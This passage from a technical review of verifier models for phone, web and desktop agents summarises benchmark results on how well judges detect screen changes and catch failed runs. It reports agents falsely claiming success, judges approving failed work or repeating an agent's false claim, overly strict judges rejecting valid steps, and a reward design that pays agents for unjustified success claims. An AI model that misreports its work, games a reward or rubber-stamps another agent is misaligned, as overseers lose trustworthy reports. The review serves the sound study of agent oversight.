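The extra call made each step take 30.8% longer on the Linux tasks and 17.7% longer on the Windows tasks. Because the agent needed fewer steps, the time per task rose less, by 15.8% on Linux and 13.3% on Windows. Token use per task rose by 14.9% and 17.9%, respectively.

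### How well models see small changes

In *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested perception without an agent. They changed one visual property of a web page at a time, such as the colour of a button or the spacing of some text. They then showed 13 models the page before and after the change and asked what was different. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 40.7% of the changes.

Most of these changes would not matter to a judge. Models did worst on details such as line spacing and rounded corners, and much better when a row of content moved or the wording changed. The best model for wording changes found 70.3% of them. But a button turning grey can be the only sign that an app has accepted a tap, and the results suggest that models could often miss it. The number of changed pixels did not predict which kinds of change the models would find, so models may also miss large changes.

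The test also included 500 pairs of identical pages. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 reported a difference in 0.4% of these, compared with 24.2% for GLM-4.6V-Flash, a small open model. Two other models never reported a false difference, but they found only about 5% of the real ones. Such models would get a perfect score on a test that included only actions that had no effect.

Small models may have particular trouble with subtle changes. In *VDiff-Bench*, Wan, Zheng and Chang (2026) showed 11 models pairs of ordinary images that always differed and gave them four answers to choose from. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters wrongly chose "no difference" on 51.3% to 80.9% of questions about properties such as brightness, noise and texture. They did better on changes to objects and text. Many phone judges use models of this size, though texture matters much less on a phone screen than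 in a photograph.

Some evidence also comes from phones. In *GUITrans2Act*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed models two consecutive phone screens and asked what the user had done between them. An answer counted only if it gave the right type of action, target and any text entered. The best general-purpose model was right on 42.4% of the transitions in one dataset and 16.6% in another. Qwen3-VL-8B, the model behind Q-Reflector, scored 23.1% and 9.6%, rising to 58.8% and 43.0% after training on this kind of question.

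These scores probably understate the models' ability, since the scoring rules could reject a correct answer with unusual wording. A judge also has an easier task because it already knows what the agent did. Still, the gain from training suggests that much of the difficulty is in understanding how apps respond to actions, and that a small model can learn some of this.

### Understanding what happens between screens

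A judge has to see what changed and also know what result the action should produce. *EvoGUI* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recorded sessions on websites, running 28 model configurations on three tests of 1,000 questions each. Gemini 3 Flash did best on all three.

| Test | Random guessing | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Put three to five shuffled screens in order | 8.0% | 58.3% |
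| Name the action between two screens, with any text typed or option chosen | 15.0% | 65.4% |
| Choose which of two screens came next | 49.9% | 83.6% |

To combine the tests, Yang and colleagues measured how much of the distance between guessing and a perfect score each model covered:

normalised score = 100 × (model's score − guessing score) / (100 − guessing score)

For the ordering test, this gives Gemini 3 Flash a score of 100 × (58.3 − 8.0) / (100 − 8.0), or about 54.7. Its average over the three tests is 60.4, the best of any model, followed by 50.7 for the next best. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 25.4, despite being trained specifically to operate screens.

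The models' mistakes in choosing the next screen are the most relevant to judges. When the wrong option came from a different session, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 99.7% of the time. When it came from at least three steps later in the same session, its accuracy fell to 67.9%. On these same-session questions, 24 of the 28 configurations scored between 40% and 60%, where guessing would score about 50%. The models could apparently tell that a screen belonged to the task, but not whether it was the direct result of the last action. A judge with this weakness might approve a step because the new screen looks like progress, even if the phone registered a tap twice and skipped a page.

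Sharper images helped with only part of the problem. Yang and colleagues had shrunk the screenshots to at most 512 pixels on their longer side. When they doubled that limit for eight Qwen models, all eight became better at naming the action and the text. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, rose from 54.8% to 62.6% on that task, but fell from 51.1% to 46.3% at telling the next screen from a later one. Reading the screen and understanding the sequence seem to be partly separate abilities.

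The researchers also replaced the screenshots with black images to check whether models could guess the answers. Qwen3.5-27B then did no better than chance at ordering screens or choosing the next one. It still named the type of action correctly in 43.1% of cases, because clicks are so common that guessing "click" is often right. With the real screenshots, it was correct in 57.5% of cases.

Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) ran similar tests on Linux desktops in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The best score for putting three screenshots in order was 65.1%. The models were better at naming the action between two screenshots. They recognised clicks well but had more trouble with drags and keyboard commands. Even Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best at keyboard commands, gave the exact keys in only 46.4% of cases.

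In some of the ordering questions, one of the three screenshots came from an unrelated recording. Telling the models the task made them better at spotting this screenshot, by 6.9 percentage points on average, but slightly worse at ordering screenshots that all belonged together. Knowing the task helps a model recognise relevant screens, but it doesn't seem to help it work out what happened.

Some actions barely change the screen. Pillai and colleagues point out that a saved file and an unsaved one may differ by a single character in the title bar. After human review, they kept only 1,550 of 2,732 recorded actions, because in the rest the two screenshots didn't clearly show what the action had been. Their benchmark therefore leaves out many of the hardest cases. On a phone, copying text can be just as hard to see, and better image recognition wouldn't help a judge if the evidence isn't on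 the screen.

### Comparing screens without describing them

Evidence-First Reflection turns changes into words. *VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) instead compares lists of numbers, called features, that represent what is in each screenshot. A neural network divides the screenshot into small patches and computes features for each one. It learns to give similar features to patches with similar content, so a slight difference in how the phone draws a button should matter less than it would in a pixel comparison.

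VisCritic uses the same network for both screenshots and subtracts the features of each patch before the action from those after it. The size of the difference for patch i is mᵢ. It then gives each patch a weight:

wᵢ = exp(mᵢ / β) / [exp(m₁ / β) + ... + exp(mₙ / β)]

Here n is the number of patches, and β, which is learned in training, controls how strongly the largest changes dominate. If three patches have differences of 0.1, 0.1 and 2, and β is 0.5, their weights are about 2%, 2% and 96%. The system combines the weighted differences with the action and the user's task. It then estimates the probability that the action succeeded, scores its progress toward the goal, and picks an error type such as "no effect" or "wrong target". The first two outputs roughly correspond to E and V.

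To test the value of this comparison, Qian built two other judges that differed mainly in how they represented the change. One used written descriptions of the expected change, and the other used raw pixel differences. The table gives their F1 scores on phone and web actions. F1 combines the share of approvals that were correct with the share of valid steps that were approved.

| Judge | Purely visual changes | Changes in content or page | No effect | Overall |
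|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written descriptions | 58.3% | 74.1% | 62.7% | 66.2% |
| Pixel differences | 71.6% | 63.8% | 78.4% | 70.5% |
| VisCritic | 84.3% | 85.6% | 84.2% | 84.6% |

Text-based judging worked worst for changes like a highlighted button, which are hard to put into words. Pixel-based judging worked worst when a new page loaded, because nearly everything changes whether or not it is the right page. VisCritic did well on both. These figures are F1 scores, which don't count the invalid steps a judge correctly rejects, so we can't compare them directly with Q-Reflector's balanced accuracy.

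The effect on phone tasks is much less certain. Qian tested VisCritic on 34 AndroidWorld tasks that were not used in its training. An agent based on Qwen2.5-VL completed 24.6% of them alone, 28.2% with the best of the other judges, and 29.8% with VisCritic. VisCritic's lead over the next-best judge was about half a task per run, which was not statistically significant.

VisCritic is fast because it doesn't generate text. It adds about 66 milliseconds per step on a data-centre GPU, even though its image network has about 6 billion parameters. But the agent gets only a score and an error type, not a written explanation like the one MobileUse's judge provides.

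The training data may also teach VisCritic to miss small changes. Qian labelled examples automatically, without people checking each one. Steps from successful runs counted as successes, even though a successful run can include mistakes. The examples of actions with no effect were pairs of screens more than 98% similar on a standard measure. A switch that moves or a cursor that appears could easily leave two screens that similar, so this rule risks teaching the judge that a successful tap did nothing. Qian acknowledges that VisCritic struggles with fine details, such as a counter going from 3 to 4, and that animations and adverts can mislead it.

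## Self-Grounded Verification and judges that agree too easily

A judge can read every screen correctly and still approve a run that failed. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for the least expensive opaque iPhone X case. The agent searches a shopping site for "iPhone X phone case", adds a case to the cart and declares the task done without ever sorting by price. The judge approves the run and praises the agent for finding the cheapest opaque case.

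The Self-Grounded Verification paper defines agreement bias as a judge's tendency to "over-validate agent behavior" despite careful instructions. The evidence comes from web and desktop agents and a simulated robot arm, and in the main tests the judges assess whole runs. The findings therefore apply only indirectly to judges that check single actions on a phone.

### How often judges approve failed runs

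Andrade and colleagues collected about 1,300 runs from two benchmarks. On VisualWebArena, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 47% of 910 tasks on shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. On OSWorld, UI-TARS-1.5 completed 22% of the desktop tasks. The researchers used the benchmarks' scoring scripts to determine which runs had succeeded. They first repaired the VisualWebArena scripts, which raised the scripts' agreement with human labels on a separate set of runs from 85% to 98%.

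Each judge received the task, plus the screenshot and action from every step. It chose success, partial success or failure, and only "success" counted as approval. The table shows six of the 14 model configurations. The "two-step" columns show the same models with a remedy called Self-Grounded Verification, which the next part explains.

| Judge | Failed runs approved | Failed runs approved, two-step | Successful runs rejected | Successful runs rejected, two-step |
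|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66% | 49% | 4% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 35% | 4% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 24% | 6% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 22% | 10% | 13% |
| o4-mini | 29% | 18% | 12% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 13% | 14% | 15% |

Without the remedy, all 14 configurations had a higher rate of false acceptance than of false rejection. Stronger models were less lenient, so current models may do better than the ones tested.

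The errors matter most when the agent often fails. On the desktop tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 97% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones. For an agent that succeeds in 22 of 100 runs, the judge approves about 21 successful runs and 29 failed ones, so most of its approvals are wrong.

Several common fixes helped only a little. On the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 56% of failed runs when it gave a verdict without explanation, and 53% when it reasoned step by step first. Taking the majority of eight verdicts lowered this only to 52%. Voting works when most of a judge's individual verdicts are right, but on failed web runs only about half were. Extended reasoning lowered the figure to 45%. Limiting the judge to "success" or "failure" raised it to 64%, perhaps because "partial success" gives a judge an easy way to withhold full approval.

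A judge may identify a problem and then excuse it. In one run, the agent's task was to buy the least expensive red blanket, but it put the first search result in the cart. A judge with detailed evaluation instructions noted that the agent hadn't compared prices and called its closing claim misleading, but still approved the run because the cart contained a red blanket.

The judges in these tests showed agreement bias even though they didn't see the agent's written reasoning. They may still have seen its closing message, which is part of the final "stop" action. Seeing the reasoning can mislead a judge further. In an example from *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a web agent failed several times to apply a filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. A GPT-4o judge repeated the claim and approved the run, although no filter was active.

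### Writing the standard before seeing the run

Self-Grounded Verification splits the judgement into two model calls:

standard = model(task, first screenshot)

verdict = model(task, whole run, standard)

In the first call, the model describes how people usually do such a task, without seeing what the agent did. In the second call, it receives the run and its own description, and judges the run against the description. The prompt includes a warning that the description may contain irrelevant points.

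In the phone-case example, the first call lists steps that include finding the right category, applying filters and sorting by price. The second call finds no sorting in the run and returns "failure" with advice to sort the results by price. The agent then decides to remove the case from the cart and look for the cheapest one.

The model evidently knew all along that finding the cheapest item involves comparing prices. Andrade and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retrieving such knowledge when the input presents it in an unhelpful form, and that training on human ratings may teach them to please more than to be accurate. They don't test either cause directly, but they do test whether the separation matters:

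| Version of the judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash, web tasks) | Failed runs approved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 53% |
| Standard and verdict in one call | 51% |
| Two calls, with nearly the same prompt | 33% |
| Two calls, with a special prompt for the standard | 29% |

Writing a standard barely helps if the model can already see the run, because it tends to write one that fits what the agent did. Ma and colleagues hid the intended action from their desktop judge for a similar reason. Q-Reflector may also fit its conditions to the result, although Guo and colleagues instruct it to ignore the new screen while writing them. A useful phone experiment would withhold that screen until the judge has written its conditions.

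GPT-4.1 mini improved the most, catching 25 percentage points more of the failed runs and gaining 14 points in overall accuracy. Most models also rejected more successful runs. Some of these rejections are disagreements with a generous scoring script. For example, an agent bought the first canvas print with grapes it found, and the script accepted the purchase. The two-step judge rejected the run because the agent never checked that the print was the cheapest. The agent may have bought the right print, but its method would often fail.

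### Giving the agent feedback during a run

A better judge is useful to an agent only if its feedback leads to more completed tasks. In the web experiments, the judge checked the work whenever the agent reported that it had finished, and the agent could continue after a rejection. In the desktop experiments, the judge checked every five steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge in both, and the figures are averages over three runs.

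| Judge | Web tasks completed | Desktop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 22% |
| Ordinary judge | 46% | 24% |
| Two-step judge | 54% | 27% |

The web gain is about 80 tasks, which is hard to attribute to chance. The desktop gain is about 18 tasks over no judge but only eight over the ordinary judge, so the second step's advantage is less certain there. On the web, the two-step judge raised token use to 2.2 times that of the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times for the ordinary judge.

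More frequent checks made little difference. Checking every five steps, instead of only at the end, raised the desktop agent's success rate from 24.9% to 26.5% and the web agent's from 54.0% to 54.9%.

The two-step judge could still be improved. In another test, the web agent attempted each task several times and wrote notes for itself after each verdict. Perfect verdicts raised its success rate by up to 21 points over three rounds, compared with up to 10 points for the two-step judge's verdicts.

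The stricter judge wrongly rejected successful work on 7.4% of web tasks. The agent still went on to succeed on 6.6% of tasks, but failed on 0.8%, or about seven tasks. Correct rejections turned failure into success on about 10% of tasks.

In one harmless case, the task was to find how many hours were on the engine of the most recently listed red boat. The agent opened the "Boats" category, scrolled down and answered 80, which was correct. The judge rejected the answer because the agent hadn't searched for "red boat". When the agent searched and gave the same answer, the judge rejected it again because the agent hadn't opened the listing. The agent opened it and answered 80 a third time, and the judge approved.

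A similar demand from the judge caused another run to fail. The task was to find the cheapest mostly white game controller "from Ohio or Pennsylvania". The agent found one in Pennsylvania, which the benchmark accepted, but the judge required the cheapest across both states. The agent couldn't get back to the Ohio listings and ran out of steps. The judge's reading seems reasonable, so the failure is partly due to the task's ambiguous wording.

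The low rate of harm may not apply to phone agents that check every action. A rejected web agent could continue from where it was, but in Mobile-Agent-v2, a false rejection can close the correct page and erase a useful action from the history.

### Why the same model can be strict on phone actions

Some evidence on whole runs does come from phones. *MobileGym* (2026), a platform for testing phone agents, manually audited a judge based on Qwen3.6-Plus. The judge was wrong on 12 of 118 runs on real phones, or 10%, and GPT-5.4 had the same error rate on those runs. The Qwen judge made no errors on 30 further runs in which the agents had obviously failed. We can't tell from these totals whether the judges were too lenient or too strict.

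Several general models are clearly too strict when they judge single phone actions. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o rejected 48% of valid phone actions and approved 15% of invalid ones. It was too lenient on web runs in the first version of Andrade and colleagues' paper, where it rejected 15% of successful runs and approved 46% of failed ones. Andrade and colleagues later corrected many of the scripts that had labelled runs as successful or failed, but those corrections alone are unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

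Whether a judge is lenient or strict therefore depends on more than the model. The two tests differ in several ways, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

In their prompt, Guo and colleagues tell the judge that descriptions of the action may be mistaken. The judge must answer "Yes" only if the evidence supports both successful execution and progress on the task, and "No" if there is any doubt. Andrade and colleagues instead tell the judge not to assume that the work is either correct or incorrect. They also tried 28 ways of asking for a rating. The judges stayed lenient, but the prompts differed mainly in the scale and its wording.

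Other phone prompts may encourage agreement by having the judge start from the agent's own account. The judge that Ye and colleagues built for Mobile-Agent-v3, for example, returns SUCCESS if the change on the screen matches the progress described in the acting model's thought and summary.

A judge of whole runs would tend to make different mistakes from a judge of single steps. A failed run can consist almost entirely of sensible steps, with one missing. No screenshot shows that the agent forgot to sort by price, so a judge of the whole run has to think of it and would tend to miss the omission. A failed tap is often easier to recognise, because the page stays the same or the wrong one opens. It is harder to recognise a valid step whose effect is small or only preparatory, so a judge of single steps would tend to miss progress.

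The evidence for this is mixed. GPT-5.2, one of the strict judges on phone actions, was also the most conservative scorer of whole runs in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026). Its false acceptance rate was only about 3% when it scored how the agents carried out their tasks. But in that system the model first writes its own list of criteria, which could make a judge stricter.

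Guo and colleagues' judge sees two screenshots, which in the live runs had less than a fifth of their original pixels. If a small change is no longer visible, the judge wrongly rejects the action, because it is instructed to answer "No" when it sees no evidence. Andrade and colleagues' judges see the whole run, with markings that show the clickable elements or where the agent clicked.

Hidden evidence can cause a judge to accept failures or reject successes. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), two people checked a desktop judge's verdicts on 518 intermediate goals. The judge wrongly accepted goals when the history suggested success but another window covered the real state. It wrongly rejected goals when the agent reached the right state but then minimised or switched windows.

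Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, ran a more controlled test on a simulated customer-support desk, inserting faults into correct runs without changing the final reply. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It had no way to detect these faults, and it flagged the correct versions just as often. When shown the steps and told to check each one, the same model caught every fault of these types and flagged none of 100 correct runs. The test can't separate the effect of the added evidence from that of the new instructions, but it shows that a judge with too little evidence can be very strict.

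### When agent and judge make the same mistake

Self-Grounded Verification can't correct a judge that misreads the evidence in the same way as the agent, because information about what the task involves doesn't help the judge interpret that evidence. In one web task, the agent had to count the buns in a picture and post the number as a comment. It posted "12", which was wrong, and the judge described the count as accurate.

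In a second case, the method caught one error but missed two others. The agent had to count the red keys in a picture and reply to a particular user with the number. It typed that there were four and stopped before submitting the comment. The judge noticed the missing submission, and the agent went back and posted the comment. The judge then approved the run, although the count was wrong and the comment was in the wrong place.

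Both the agent and the judge used Gemini 2.5 Flash in these runs, so the model was judging its own work. Using a different model as the judge doesn't necessarily help. With ordinary judging, Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 53% of the failed web runs by an agent based on the same model, while the older and weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash approved 72%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash approved fewer failures, 37%, when the agent used Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o. Those agents were weaker, completing about a third of the tasks, and their failures were probably easier to spot, so the lower rate isn't clear evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash favors its own work.

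Adding more judges has limits too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic judges, cites a finding that the errors of nine leading models overlap so much that a panel of all nine is worth only about as much as two judges with independent errors.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge is most useful when it reads evidence the agent did not use. For the buns, this could mean an enlarged picture or, as Andrade and colleagues suggest, a separate model built to count objects.

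## Coati and evidence recorded by the phone

A phone can supply evidence that doesn't depend on how well a model reads a screenshot. Android keeps a description of the elements on the screen, and software can work out which pixels changed after a tap. Ying, Shi and colleagues built the agent in *Coati* around such evidence. They argue that a model should propose each action, but that the agent should use the phone's records to determine what happened.

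Most phone agents run on a separate computer, which sends commands to the phone over a developer connection called the Android Debug Bridge (ADB). Coati is an app that the user installs on the phone. It reads and operates other apps through Android's accessibility service, which also supports tools such as screen readers.

### What Coati records

Coati collects four kinds of evidence:

- The accessibility tree is Android's description of the screen elements, such as a switch with its label, position and current state.
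- Pixel and text changes show what happened at and around the element the agent acted on.
- Result screens are the last screens that the agent reached in each app it used.
- Loop records cover actions that the software repeated over a list. They include the items it handled, why it stopped and whether it reached the end of the list.

In the alarm task, the tree might show the vibration switch as "on" before a tap and "off" afterwards. The software can read both values without a model.

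These records can have gaps. Games and custom-drawn apps may have no usable tree, in which case Coati has a model describe the screenshot. On 14 test screens, the descriptions covered only 51.7% of the elements, or 63.7% with text-recognition software. At first, Android also marked everything beneath Coati's own floating window as invisible, which left only 2 of 63 elements in one tree.

### Five verdicts

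Coati has five verdicts for an action. The examples in the table apply them to the alarm task.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example | What Coati does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUCCESS | The expected change occurred | The plus button opens the time picker | Continues |
| FAILED | The action had no effect, or the expected screen is missing | The list doesn't move after a swipe | Reports the failure to the model, which plans again |
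| DRIFTED | The agent has reached a screen that doesn't fit the task | The calendar opens | Recovers from there or ends the run |
| UNEXPECTED | The screen changed, but not as predicted | An old alarm opens for editing | Plans from the new screen |
| UNKNOWN | There is too little evidence | A loading page covers the app | Looks again without assuming success |

UNEXPECTED covers surprising results that may still be useful, such as the old alarm's editing screen. VeriGUI would label that result NO_CHANGE, the same label it would give a tap that did nothing.

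Coati's judge can answer UNKNOWN instead of guessing, then look again a moment later. Q-Reflector has to answer "Yes" or "No" even when a loading page hides the result, so it may accept a failed action or reject a successful one. Looking again helps only if the evidence eventually appears on that screen.

The verdicts still overlap if the agent opens the calendar on purpose, because both SUCCESS and DRIFTED would then be correct by their definitions.

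### A slow route and a fast route

On Coati's slow route, a large model chooses an action and writes down the expected outcome. A second model call then checks the screens from before and after the action against that outcome and returns one of the five verdicts. This resembles VeriGUI's check, except that Coati's judge receives both screens. The verdict is still a model's judgement, and in the AndroidWorld tests the same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose the actions and judged them.

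The fast route relies more on the phone. The software lists the possible actions on the current screen, and a smaller model picks one. In the same answer, the model judges the previous action, so the check needs no extra call. Meanwhile, the software makes its own comparison:

1. It divides the screenshots from before and after into a grid and compares the brightness of each cell.
2. It notes where any changes lie relative to the element that the agent acted on.
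3. It compares the text on the two screens and reads the element's new state, such as whether a switch is now on.

If this comparison gives a definite verdict, it overrides the model's.

The software reports "no change" only if no cell of the grid has changed. Any change on or next to the target, however small, counts as evidence that the action had an effect. This should prevent many false rejections, such as those of the desktop judge that missed a thin text cursor and rejected the same click four times. But after a failed tap, an animated advert elsewhere on the screen could rule out a "no change" verdict, and the model would then have to decide whether the tap had worked.

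A changed pixel shows that something happened, but the change may not have helped with the task. If the agent turns vibration on by mistake, the switch still moves. The software derives the expected result from the type of action, so that result may be only that a tapped switch changes. Identifying the change as the wrong one requires a model that has been given the task. The phone's evidence therefore helps mostly with E (execution success) and much less with V (task progress).

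### When to give up on an action

Coati also has a rule for stopping an agent that keeps trying the same thing. It counts failed attempts in a row:

N = the largest n for which the last n attempts all had the same action and target, started from the same screen, and received FAILED or DRIFTED

Taps that land close together count as taps on the same target. Waiting or taking a screenshot doesn't change the count, but any successful action resets it. If the agent taps the plus button twice without effect, waits, and taps it again without effect, N is 3. If it then swipes the list and the list moves, N resets to 0. An UNKNOWN verdict also resets the count, so a lack of evidence alone doesn't trigger the rule.

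The narrow definition is meant to avoid stopping agents that are still making progress. Mobile-Agent-E, by comparison, ended a run after any three failures in a row. An earlier version of Coati completed 72.4% of AndroidWorld tasks, and 14 of its 32 failures were runs that stopped with steps remaining. Another ten ran out of steps after newly opened apps appeared as blank screens. Ying and colleagues introduced the rule about repeated targets, made the agent wait for apps to appear, and changed how it moved sliders. With these changes, the agent completed nine of the tasks it had failed.

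### Checking that the whole task is done

When the agent claims a task is complete, a model compares the evidence with the values the task requires. The evidence is the current screen, the last result screen from every other app the agent used, and any loop record. If the model rejects the claim, the agent gets the reason and continues working. If the check can't run, Coati reports the task as "unverified" instead of done. An earlier version reported two tasks as done after the check timed out.

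Loop records matter when a result doesn't fit on one screen. One task was to hide every listing marked "Sold" in a car marketplace app, which had six. Before Coati kept loop records, it hid one listing and reported that it had finished. The check accepted this because the other five were further down the page. With loop records, the check could test whether the software had reached the end of the list, and Coati completed the task in all five runs.

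The same lack of evidence can make a judge too strict. In a run that used only the slow route, the agent finished a repetitive task correctly, but the check rejected its claim of success three times because no single screen showed all six items.

### Results on AndroidWorld

Ying and colleagues compared Coati with other agents on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. All the agents used Gemini 3.8 Flash and had the same step limits.

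| Agent | Trials | Tasks completed | Completion claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coati | 3 | 86.5% | 5.4% |
| Artemis, with the same access to the phone | 3 | 77.6% | Not reported |
| FinalRun | 1 | 59.9% | 14.5% |
| Midscene | 1 | 59.1% | 7.5% |

The step limits account for much of Coati's lead. The other agents normally plan for up to about 120 steps, but a simple AndroidWorld task allows only about ten. Most of their failures came from running out of steps. These agents complete around 90% of the tasks in their developers' own tests, sometimes by changing app data directly over ADB.

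Other results on the same benchmark also vary widely with the set-up. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 62.1% of the tasks. Five agents had scores of 100% on the public leaderboard in early November 2026, according to *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026).

Coati clearly did better than FinalRun on false claims, but not clearly better than Midscene. If nearly all of Midscene's successes came with a completion claim, it made about six false claims in its single trial, compared with Coati's average of about five per trial. The percentage of completion claims that were false is lower for Coati mainly because it completed, and correctly reported completing, many more tasks.

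All of Coati's AndroidWorld runs used the slow route at every step, so they don't test the idea that a device verdict should override a model's. The main tests of the fast route used everyday tasks. In one test, Coati attempted nine tasks three times each on a physical phone. With the fast route available, it succeeded in all 27 runs and averaged 105.2 seconds per task, compared with 26 successes and 137.5 seconds with the slow route alone. The fast route evidently works on such tasks, but these results don't show how often the phone's evidence corrected the model, or how often either was right.

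### What the checks changed

To test the checks, Ying and colleagues ran Coati once on AndroidWorld without them. Nine of its 112 completion claims were false (8.0%). With the checks on, 16 of the 299 claims accepted over three trials were false (5.4%). The rate was about a third lower, but the difference could easily be chance. At the original rate, about 24 of the 299 claims would have been false, only eight more than the actual number.

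The next table uses the paper's totals to show what happened to the tasks that didn't end in an accepted claim. It gives the average number of tasks per trial across the three trials with checks.

| Outcome | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Done and reported as done | 103 | 94.3 |
| Done but not reported as done | 1 | 6.0 |
| Not done but reported as done | 9 | 5.3 |
| Not done and not reported as done | 3 | 10.3 |

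With the checks, Coati made about four fewer false claims per trial, but it also failed to report about five more completed tasks as done. In some of these cases, it may have reached the step limit just after finishing the task. In others, the final check may have rejected correct work.

That check rejected 61 claims over the three trials, about 20 per trial, even though the trial without checks had only nine false claims. Unless that trial was unusual, many of the rejected claims were probably true. Ying and colleagues report that the agent went on to solve 40 of the 61 tasks, but it may already have solved some of them when the check rejected its claim.

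Overall success was 89.7% without the checks and 86.5% with them. One of the three trials with checks also reached 89.7%, so the difference may be normal variation. The test removed both the verdicts on single actions and the final check, so it can't show what each contributed.

The checks may have helped Coati more with reporting its failures accurately. It reported 9 of 12 failed tasks as done without the checks, and 16 of 47 with them.

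*DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of figure for five agents on tasks that span phones, Linux computers and a simulated smart home. Of the failed runs, 58.3% ended in a false completion claim, and the rest ran out of steps or time. The share of false claims ranged from 38.1% for Qwen3.7-Plus to 75.0% for GPT-5.5. A low share doesn't necessarily mean good judgement, because an agent that gets stuck never claims to have finished.

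### Reading typed text back from the phone

Favreau and colleagues tested similar checks in an agent called mobile-use. After typing, its software reads the text field and compares the contents with the intended text. If it can't read the field, it returns "unverifiable", much like Coati's UNKNOWN. Of 387 checks, 14 found a mismatch and another 14 were unverifiable. The agent then entered the text correctly after only two of the 14 mismatches, so reliable detection rarely led to correction.

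The agent also has a program that detects repeated actions and a model that checks each requirement before the task ends. To measure how much each part helped, Favreau and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran 90 AndroidWorld tasks twice.

| Version of the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 79.4% |
| Without the text comparison | 78.9% |
| Without the detector for repeated actions | 80.0% |
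| Without the final check | 76.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, so the tests don't show that any one check is essential. The checks may partly substitute for one another, since a final check can catch a typing error that the text comparison would have caught earlier. An improved version of the agent with such checks completed an average of 98.0% of all 116 tasks over three new sets of task details.

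### Errors that the screen doesn't show

Ying and colleagues looked at seven tasks that FinalRun or Midscene had solved but Coati mostly failed. Coati ran out of steps on three. On the other four, it reported that the task was complete, and the final screen didn't show the error.

One task was to take a photo. In two of three trials, the shutter button didn't respond to Coati's taps, but the final check approved Coati's claim that it had taken the photo, because a camera's viewfinder looks the same before and after a photo. Another task was to set the brightness to the maximum. Coati tapped the end of the slider, which then looked full, but the setting was slightly below the maximum. It failed this task in all three trials. In a calendar task, the agent stopped on a page that showed an event's date but not its time, and it twice reported the wrong hour.

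The phone contains the missing facts, such as whether a new photo file exists and the exact brightness value. AndroidWorld's scoring code can inspect the phone's state directly, while Coati relies on what it can observe through the interface. Coati's evidence is more precise than a model's reading of a screenshot, but much of it still comes from the screen.

### Repeating steps and stopping too soon

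The value of this evidence also depends on how agents fail. Gu and colleagues classified the failed runs of three screen-operating agents on 103 AndroidWorld tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 summarised each run, a clustering tool grouped the summaries, and Claude then assigned each group one main type of failure. In a check of 60 runs, Claude and human reviewers agreed on 56 when sorting them into three broad classes.

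| Main type of failure | Share of classified failures | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result or method | 40.4% | Inventing entries instead of reading them from an image or video (11.8%) |
| Repeated steps | 35.9% | Repeating one action until the steps ran out (27.3%) |
| Premature stopping | 23.7% | Answering right after opening an app, without reading the screen (11.8%) |

Recorded evidence should help most with repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged. A final check should catch many cases where the agent stops too early. In 9.0% of the failures, for example, the agent filled in a dialog or moved a slider and declared the task complete before confirming the change.

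Wrong results are harder to catch. In 4.5% of the failures, the agent deleted or moved the wrong item, or handled only the first of several. Deleting the wrong file changes the screen, as deleting the right one does, so comparing pixels would suggest that both actions worked. Even some repeated steps change the screen. In 5.3% of the failures, the agent replayed the same series of taps to delete several items, although the list shifted after each deletion.

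The 23.7% for premature stopping leaves out some false completion claims. An agent that invents an expense or deletes the wrong file may also claim to have finished, but Gu and colleagues would count that run under "wrong result or method".

### Training agents to look for proof

When the current screen doesn't show the result of an action, an agent can sometimes find evidence elsewhere. After tapping the shutter button, for example, it could open the gallery and look for a new photo. *SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to collect this kind of evidence before they end a task.

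The agent submits one to three pieces of evidence, each made up of an action and the screen that followed. It can choose them from steps it has already taken or take extra steps to create them. In one example, it records an expense and then opens the list of transactions to show the new entry. The final screen alone may be poor evidence, because the agent might have returned to the home page or the proof may depend on seeing what a particular action changed.

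A separate judge receives the task, the agent's closing message and the chosen evidence, but not the whole run. It must assume that anything the evidence doesn't show didn't happen. During training, the judge assessed each submission three times, and the submission counted as a success if the judge approved it at least twice. The agent earned 0.2 points for relevant evidence and another 0.8 if the evidence proved success.

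These rewards give the agent little reason to admit failure. Evidence that proves a task failed still earns 0.2. If the agent claims success anyway, and the judge wrongly approves with probability q, its average reward is:

0.2 + 0.8q

This reward is never less than the reward for an honest admission. The agent's instructions also forbid it from saying that a task is impossible. The training therefore depends on the judge to catch false claims and doesn't directly teach the agent to avoid them.

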